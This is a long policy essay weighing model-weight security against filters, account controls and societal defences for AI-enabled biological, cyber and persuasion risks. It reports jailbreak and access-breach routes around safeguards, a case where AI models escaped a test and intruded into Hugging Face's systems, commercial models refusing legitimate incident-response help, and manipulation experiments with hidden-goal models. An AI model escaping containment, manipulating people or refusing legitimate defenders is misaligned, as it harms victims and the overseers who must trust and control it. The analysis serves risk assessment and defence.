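But according to Zhang, who wrote the study on profiling attackers, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and released it.

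That comparison soon went out of date. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, as a precaution, applied the safeguards it uses for models at its High threshold for biology. In December, DeepSeek published V3.2-Speciale, which Zhang notes scored higher than GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. Those tests didn't measure biology, but open models have improved since then, and it is fairly likely that at least one has now passed the level at which OpenAI and Anthropic began to add protections in 2025.

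If so, the protections on Claude Opus 4 now prevent little, because novices can get similar help from a model they download. Anthropic's safeguards mainly matter for what its newest models can do that the best open models can't. OpenAI's test also needs to be repeated for each new open model, because the result for gpt-oss-120b depended on which other models existed in summer 2025.

### How a theft could reach a novice

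For a theft to put a frontier model in a novice's hands, someone able to get past the developer's security would have to steal the weights and then publish them, sell them or lose control of them. The novice would then have to find the weights and enough chips to run them, or find someone offering the model as a service. Even then, the theft would help the novice only if the model were better at biology than the open models available at the time, and the novice would still have to succeed in the laboratory.

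In its February report, Anthropic considered this possibility and called it unlikely, because the theft would be difficult and the thief would then have to make the model widely available without the company noticing and shutting it down. This is a good argument if the thief runs the model as an online service, since a novice who needs help for months can't rely on a website that may disappear next week. The argument is poor if the thief releases the weights themselves, because anyone who downloads a copy can keep it for good. The novice would still need chips to run it, but a small group with some money and technical skill could rent them for a few hours at a time.

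Getting help through an account takes far fewer steps than stealing the weights. The novice needs a jailbreak or a well-disguised request, and until April 2026 a novice working for one of Anthropic's contractors would have needed neither. Open models require no deception. Against novices, weight security therefore matters considerably less than good filters and careful decisions about which models to publish.

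This supports Google's argument that the likely users of such a model are weak thieves. Anthropic agrees with Google that robust defences against an attack are hard to build, and adds that an attack might come with little warning. But weak defences are a reason for more security, because they make every leak more harmful. Google's case for modest security therefore depends on who the thieves are. It is strong for novices if leaks are rare, and much weaker for expert teams.

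### Expert teams and new weapons

Anthropic treats new weapons as a separate threat from known ones. A team with money and trained scientists can probably make a known weapon without AI, so a model would help such a team most with designing something worse than any past pandemic. Anthropic concentrates on biology because it thinks an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities time to notice.

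In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its best model couldn't yet give such teams much help. When scientists with doctorates used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus, their procedures contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out serious concern. Experts who questioned the model for two days generally found it fast and wide-ranging but not reliably original, and poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

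By August the company was less confident. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said its models might significantly help the relevant attackers but did not reach its threshold for new weapons. It had recently rewritten that threshold to cover models that can replace scarce human experts, rather than models that significantly help. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts expert replacement as the main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. This worry seems right, since a team with most of the experts it needs might be held up by a single problem that a model could solve.

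In the August report, Anthropic also estimated how likely such an attack is. According to thezvi, it put the chance that a given actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten actors.

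thezvi thinks several of these numbers are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, given how often laboratories have had accidents. The chance of success should also rise as models improve, so an estimate made for current models could soon be out of date. Even 1 in 50 per decade would be a serious risk for an event worse than Covid-19.

Such teams have more reason than novices to steal weights or buy them from a thief. They can pay for the computing power to run the model, and a private copy would let them work for years without any developer seeing their questions. Some may belong to governments. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and says that frontier models could speed these up. Anthropic doesn't claim that its current weight security would stop these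 attackers.

According to rud.is, Anthropic expects attackers to have more reason to steal weights as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use its models without safeguards by other means. Expert teams are the attackers most able to steal weights.

But a team might find it easier to place someone inside an organisation exempt from Anthropic's biological filters than to steal terabytes of weights from a guarded data centre. Anthropic exempts some trusted customers because legitimate research often looks like weapons research. In February, one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. Anthropic also offered a version without the filters on secure government networks to people with a US security clearance, which millions of people hold.

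Anthropic vets exempt organisations and watches for leaked access keys. It can also revoke an exemption, but it can't revoke a thief's access to stolen weights. For expert teams, weight security and vetting exempt users may therefore matter about equally. As models come closer to replacing rare specialists, weight security will probably matter more, because a team will have more to gain from using a stolen model privately for years.

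### A leak is permanent, but a filter can be repaired

The main objection to ranking filters above weight security is that a developer can fix a filter but can never recall a leaked model. How much this matters depends on how long the leaked model stays better than what anyone can download. In the earlier invented example, better security and a better filter cut the chance of access by the same amount. Under those assumptions:

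> Years a leaked model must stay useful for security to match the filter = 1 ÷ chance that the thief leaks it

The model would have to stay useful to novices for ten years if there is a 10% chance that the thief leaks it, or for two years if the chance is 50%.

Open models have recently matched the general ability of closed ones within three to eight months, so a leaked model would usually lose its advantage soon. Biology could be an exception. If open developers leave dangerous material out of their training data, a leaked model that learned it could remain unusually helpful for many years. The objection is therefore strongest if open developers exclude this material. If they include it, a leak still can't be undone, but it would soon make little difference because open models would catch up.

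The comparison also depends on the developer noticing when a filter fails. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. In February 2026 it said it wasn't aware of any public universal jailbreak, but that fixing those its testers had found was taking longer than it had hoped. The gap on the contractor platforms lasted eleven months because nobody knew about it. A filter that stays broken for a year loses much of its advantage over weight security, although this one was missing only for contractors.

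Anthropic has since become better at finding weaknesses in its filters. In October 2026 it reported comparing an automated testing system with the outside hackers it pays to attack its biological filters. Both were given the same eight questions to use against three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the hackers had had weeks or months.

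This should help the company fix its filters sooner. But attackers could build something similar with an open model, and they need only one method that works. Developers will probably have to run such tests continuously to stay ahead.

Being able to change a filter also lets a developer start with one that is too strict. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its filter sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, but it still blocked professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Some legitimate biologists therefore still can't use the model for their research. Weight security doesn't turn away such customers, so it may be worth having even where it removes less risk than a filter does.

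Weight security has improved more slowly. thezvi notes that in August 2026 Anthropic was still protecting its weights only to the standard it had introduced in May 2025, although its models had become far more capable. In October the company said that it had built prototypes of isolated research systems and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Isolation might eventually keep the weights out of the hands of a state's weapons programme. Filters on customer accounts can't stop a state from using a model once it has the weights.

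### DNA screening, detection and stockpiles

Screening DNA orders is probably the quickest societal defence to expand. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A willing company could start within months, because it mostly needs software and staff to review suspicious orders. Covering every supplier would take much longer because it requires rules in many countries, and until then attackers can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

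Screening is well suited to stopping novices. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and the materials they asked for, but about 95% failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to buy those materials, and someone could notice each purchase. Screening is less reliable against expert teams, who may be able to make what they need and whose designs may not resemble anything on a screening list.

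Detection can limit the spread of disease after an attack, though it doesn't prevent the attack. Health authorities can test sewage or samples from hospital patients for unfamiliar viruses to find an outbreak before many people are seriously ill. Some of this testing already happens, but extending it to most large cities and airports would probably take years because it requires laboratories, trained staff and permanent funding. Detection also achieves little unless governments act quickly on a warning.

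Masks and other protective equipment work against many pathogens, including new ones. Governments could stockpile them within a year or two if manufacturers had the capacity, and would then have to keep replacing them as they expired. Vaccines are more specific. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast.

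Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability therefore helps most with known pathogens, because researchers can start work on vaccines today. They can't start on a vaccine for a new pathogen until it appears, so delay helps only with general preparations, such as protective equipment, monitoring and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

Unlike filters and weight security, these preparations would also help against natural pandemics. In its February report, Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. At that cost, reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $16 billion a year to the United States alone. Governments therefore have good reason to pay for these preparations even if AI helps attackers very little.

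## Cyberattacks: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected partners use it, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A few outsiders reportedly gained access the same day through a contractor's login, though nobody reported that the weights were stolen.

Most known misuse of AI for hacking has also involved accounts on AI services or downloaded open models rather than stolen weights. But theft is a more direct worry for hacking than for biological weapons, because the states most able to steal a model already run hacking operations and would have an immediate use for it.

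### Why Anthropic held the model back

By the announcement on 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Other developers would probably have similar models before long.

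Government tests supported Anthropic's view of the model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on a set of UK AISI's expert-level hacking problems that no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A later version completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and beat a second simulation, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI pointed out that a model can improve a lot between releases, so a test at launch may understate the capabilities a thief could steal a few months later.

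Anthropic called the partnership Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations took part at first and used the model to search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more members.

A public version, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June. According to mythos.one, a website about the models, Fable 5 passes high-risk questions to a less capable model, while Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards for trusted partners. The site's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards. If so, anyone who stole the model behind the public product would probably get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations.

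### How outsiders got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported, on 21 April, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's login. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

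Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's systems. The timing fits the contractor incident that Anthropic disclosed in August.

Anthropic could end this breach by disabling a login. If the group had copied the weights on 7 April, Anthropic could not have cut off its access, and the partners' head start in fixing their software might have ended on the first day.

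| Type of security | What it protects | Examples of measures | Would it have stopped this breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | The file | Output limits, approval by several people | No |
| Account security | The running model | Logins that open only the models a person works on, alerts for unusual use | Probably |
| Supplier security | Access that outside companies hold | Vetting contractors, checking their systems, removing access they don't need | Possibly |

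Supplier security gets harder as more organisations join. Suppose each partner has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Giving defenders early access still seems worth this risk as long as partners get accounts and not copies of the weights, because the developer can close an account.

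An access breach can also put the weights at risk. Someone with unsupervised access to a model that is good at hacking could use it to attack the company that made it, or a competitor. Hacktron's test, which used Claude against OpenAI, showed that this can work.

### Misuse through ordinary accounts

The best-documented case is the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Claude examined the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

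Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

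Criminals have used the same route. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid.

Both cases suggest that an attacker can automate much of a hacking campaign without stealing the weights. But Anthropic caught these attackers because their requests passed through its servers, so a state might still want the weights in order to run the model where Anthropic can't see its requests.

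By late 2026 attackers could choose from more models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access to models through illegal resellers. Artex, the most common of these programs, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission.

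Weight security doesn't prevent attackers from getting access through resellers or open models. Identity checks and limits on resale could reduce access through resellers. Nobody can cut off access to the open models, so the remaining option there is for targets to improve their defences.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The advantage came from speed, scale, persistence and lower cost. This still does harm because a weakness that nobody had exploited is no longer safe to leave unfixed. But the findings suggest that ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and protecting passwords, would have stopped many of the attacks.

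Developers have made their filters harder to get past. OpenAI reports that in tests that used tricks to request forbidden hacking help, its Astra model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of working, there is a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts works. However, monitoring can detect repeated attempts, and OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Filters and monitoring together are therefore much stronger than the refusal rate alone would suggest.

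### What the newest models can do

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, it had no deliberately planted weak route for the model to find.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network as having separate sections for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own system for controlling accounts. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. It had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The model received no instructions beyond this goal.

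| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row imply a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, with 95% confidence. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). UK AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and had expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

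Besides running known attacks, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier simulations. Such original research matters because a defender who has fixed every known flaw may still be vulnerable to it.

Several test conditions favoured the models. UK AISI switched off their safeguards, so the results are close to what a thief with the weights could achieve and don't represent what an ordinary customer would get. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), makes the same point about safeguards in its abstract. A setup error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. UK AISI considers this similar to starting with a foothold inside the network.

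The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI defender watched for intruders. One of Windows' stronger password protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection or do real damage on a live network.

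Other conditions made the task harder or easier by amounts that are hard to judge. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most real ones and used no cloud services, so the models had fewer ways to break in but also less to search. UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them.

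Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on networks like this one at the median price. A customer would still have to get past the safeguards and risk getting caught, but a thief with enough computing power to run the stolen model would face neither the developer's safeguards nor its monitoring.

These results also affect weight security. RAND defined its classes of attacker in 2024, when a sophisticated operation needed a team of skilled people. If a model can do much of that work for a few hundred dollars, a criminal group might attempt operations that RAND would have expected only from a state. Defences that met SL3 against the attackers of 2024 may therefore no longer meet it against those of 2026.

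### What open models can do by comparison

Open models are six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, according to the newest estimates. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September 2026, so if the lag holds, an open model would match it in March or April 2027. That date is only a rough guide, because UK AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag couldn't be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the sudden jump that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

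At that time, the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps in the older network simulation and then stalled. This seriously limits fully automated attacks, but it matters less to a skilled hacker who can take over when the model gets stuck.

Open models are also cheaper. An attempt on that simulation using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per problem and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short problems that both always solved. A criminal who wants to try known weaknesses on thousands of companies may be better off with the weaker model.

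Stealing a frontier model therefore helps attackers most when their targets are well defended, because a few months of progress in AI can then determine whether the attack works. Attackers who look for easy victims gain little, because they can already download a model that is good enough.

### Can defenders adapt fast enough?

Google's reason for recommending only SL2+ for models with dangerous hacking abilities is that defenders can adapt and automate.

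The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Project Glasswing shows that a developer can give defenders a dangerous ability first, and that they can use it to find flaws on a large scale. Developers have since fixed many of these flaws. By November, major technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in single updates, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, although they expected one.

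The NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. Both statements could be true, since attackers may use AI for more of their work without exploiting more flaws overall. But the quiet months are weak evidence that defenders have won, because attackers may have needed time to learn the tools.

A British government centre is also testing frontier models on its own cyber defence, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. If such systems can spot and shut out an intruder within minutes, they might stop a model that needs 15 hours to cross a network. Google's argument depends most on whether automated defence would work, but UK AISI's results don't settle this because Zero Energy had no such defender.

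Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, doubts that defenders will keep up. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an automated attack crashes the target, but a hospital can't let a program disconnect machines or install untested updates if a mistake might interrupt treatment. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but someone will still have to give them permission to act.

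Old equipment is also a problem. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for weaknesses in British organisations that AI can now find and exploit, and it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Some industrial machines run software that its maker no longer updates. Replacing these machines can take years, so a few months of early access to a model does little for their owners beyond showing them what to isolate.

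Slow repairs don't justify unlimited spending on weight security, though, because the security stops helping once an equally capable open model is available. Suppose better security cuts a state's chance of stealing a model by 15 percentage points, and that having the model raises its chance of a successful major attack by 2 points for every year the target stays vulnerable. For a bank that repairs its systems in two months, the security removes 0.05 points of risk. For a hospital that takes three years, it removes 0.9 points if no equally capable open model appears in that time, but only 0.15 points if one appears after six months, since the state then no longer needs the stolen model. After that, only repairs to the hospital's systems reduce the risk.

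The speed of some attacks is a better objection to Google's argument. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix for the most important flaw the tools exploited a month earlier. In May a program called WannaCry used one of the tools to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. In June another program, NotPetya, used the same tool and spread across the networks of several multinational companies within hours. The White House later put NotPetya's damage at $10 billion.

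Those attacks partly support Google's position, because organisations that had installed the fix were much safer. But many defenders hadn't installed it, even though they'd had weeks or months to do so. Once the programs were spreading, people had no time to adapt. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected, so it could spread to computers that had the fix.

There is little evidence about how likely a thief is to leak a stolen model, but the same history is relevant. A very capable intelligence agency failed to keep a valuable hacking tool secret, and the US and British governments blamed North Korea and Russia for the worst attacks that followed. Model weights would spread more slowly because they are far larger than a hacking tool and need expensive chips to run. Even so, a state that steals a model may not be able to keep it to itself.

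Google's argument therefore works reasonably well for a model already on sale, because criminals can get much of the same ability from accounts and open models, and states have other options. It works less well for a model that a developer is withholding because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defenders keep their head start only if nobody else has the model, and a state is the attacker most likely to steal it. For those few months, protection closer to SL4 would be worth considerable expense, although no developer appears able to provide it yet.

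OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view, since it strengthened the protection of Astra's weights before releasing the model. The August open letter on AI-enabled hacking described a "limited window" for businesses and governments to prepare. A theft of model weights could shorten it.

### When filters stop the defenders

Controls on hacking requests also block people trying to stop an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had broken out of a test got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models refused, so the investigators used an open model.

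An investigator has to show the model malicious code and ask what it does, how it got in and what it could do next. An attacker who wants to improve the same code would ask similar questions. A filter can check the text of a request and perhaps the account's history, but these may not show whether the person is an investigator or an attacker, so it may refuse both.

Developers deal with this by vetting defenders in advance. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations, and OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals through a programme called Daybreak. According to Thesis9, OpenAI continues to monitor users in the programme. Vetting should help large security companies most. A small business that discovers an intruder probably hasn't applied for access and can't wait for approval.

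Developers could offer emergency access through a government agency that confirms the attack is real, though attackers would try to exploit that too. Organisations can also keep an open model ready on their own machines, which keeps details of the intrusion in-house. The Hugging Face case is therefore evidence of a benefit of open models as well as a drawback of filters.

Weight security does not stop defenders or biologists from using a model. But it can rarely replace a filter against hacking, because so many attackers use the model through accounts.

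### The cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that several AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Their joint statement said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and to remove several older methods, including some that many websites rely on.

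OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses. They said the flaws "have always existed" and that they would not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Both companies plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

A spy could benefit from this without stealing either company's weights, because the valuable secret is the method, which might fit in a 100-kilobyte document. The output limit that would delay the theft of the weights by nearly twelve weeks would delay the theft of that document by less than half a second. A mathematician who had read the document could also explain the main idea in conversation.

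Protecting the method requires different measures, such as limiting how many people know it, keeping the work on isolated machines, and controlling what the company's models write to shared files. Weight security still helps indirectly, because someone who stole the unreleased model might use it to find the same weaknesses again. A competitor with an equally good model might also find them, especially now that everybody knows they exist, so secrecy will probably do little more than delay their rediscovery.

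Newer encryption protects messages sent after the switch. It does nothing for those that someone has already copied, and Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to unlock it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for the same problem with quantum computers:

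> Data is at risk if: years it must stay secret + years until the switch > years until an adversary can break the encryption

Suppose a government file must stay secret for ten years after it is sent, its owner switches encryption in six months, and an adversary obtains the method in three years. If the adversary intercepts the file as it is sent, just before the switch, it could read the file for the last seven and a half of those ten years. If the companies could keep the method secret for another four years, the adversary could read it for only the last three and a half.

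The adversaries in this case are mostly intelligence services, since few others intercept data on a large scale and store it for years. OpenAI and Anthropic are also less able to keep them out than any other attackers. Switching sooner is the most reliable way to protect future messages, and any organisation can start without knowing what the flaws are. For messages an adversary has already collected, the main protection left is keeping the method secret.

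## Manipulation: what large persuasion experiments imply

Someone who wants to change people's minds with AI has little reason to steal a frontier model. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded people about as well as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o after researchers added a second model to choose its replies. The propagandists and fraudsters that developers have caught used ordinary accounts, and their main difficulty was reaching people.

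### The 77,000-person study

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) tested 19 language models on about 77,000 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The model had instructions to argue for one of 707 positions. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

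On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training moved people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points with a single 200-word message and 3.6 points more when they could talk to it.

The experiments also compared ways to make a model more persuasive.

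| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Having a second model choose the best of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the 3.5-point gain came from how OpenAI trained the later one after its initial training. Personal information, which features in many warnings about AI propaganda, made little difference.

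The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims, and each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model probably invents some claims when it has to produce more facts than its training supplied.

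### How a small model caught up

The small model was Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta had published. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved. Llama then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. According to the study's 2025 preprint, this raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version had a larger effect, 11.8 points.

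The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as concluding that "very small, widely-available models" can be tuned to persuade as well as massive proprietary ones. This is slightly too strong, because a proprietary model, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's paid service, chose the replies. Training Llama directly on persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

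A propagandist who copied this method in 2025 would therefore have needed an OpenAI account, not stolen weights, and OpenAI could have closed that account. Open models have since overtaken GPT-4o, so someone could now build the whole system from downloadable models.

The conversations are harder to get than the models. In later experiments, the same group paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, which a state or a large political campaign could easily afford. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, doesn't let them share most transcripts, partly because anyone could use transcripts with measured effects to train a more persuasive model. Keeping such data private may do more to prevent this harm than better protecting a frontier model's weights.

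A thief who stole the best GPT-4o in 2025 would have gained 2.8 points of persuasion per conversation over Llama with its reply-chooser. If 40% of that gain lasted a month, about 1.1 points would have remained. The thief would also still have had to find people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

### Stronger than experts, but short-lived

Newer models persuade better than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several frontier models against ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

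The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. A cheap open model can also write long replies quickly, which is another reason to doubt that persuasion requires the best models' weights.

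When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The same study also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

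These experiments measured persuasion of every kind, including honest argument. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at manipulation, defined as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the financial experiment, for example, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one while the model argued for one of them.

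Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as frightening them or inventing a deadline. Others talked to one that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. In the political experiments, the model instructed to manipulate used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies, and the other model did so in 8.8% without being instructed to.

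More manipulation often didn't produce more change in beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the version with the hidden goal was sometimes less effective than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a result in one subject or country holds in another. Their study covers only direct conversations with a model, not the use of a model to write propaganda for others to post.

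### What real influence operations achieved

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a better idea of how propagandists work. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same person later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and the use of AI models, many of them Chinese, that ran on the operators' own machines.

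OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that had used ChatGPT to translate and write posts. Some of the posts were batches of short comments that apparently unrelated accounts then published on X and Telegram.

In the operations OpenAI examined, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting account mattered more than the use of AI. Even the widely viewed posts probably changed few minds, since a view may last only a second or two, whereas the persuasion experiments measured the effect of whole conversations.

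Anthropic also says it disrupted influence operations and scams between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos. Timing may explain part of this, since Fable only went on sale in June. But their use of weaker models suggests that they did not need the best model available.

### Politics, fraud and the assistant people already use

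Persuasive models could do harm in ways other than propaganda. A criminal could use one to defraud particular people, and a popular assistant could gradually influence its own users.

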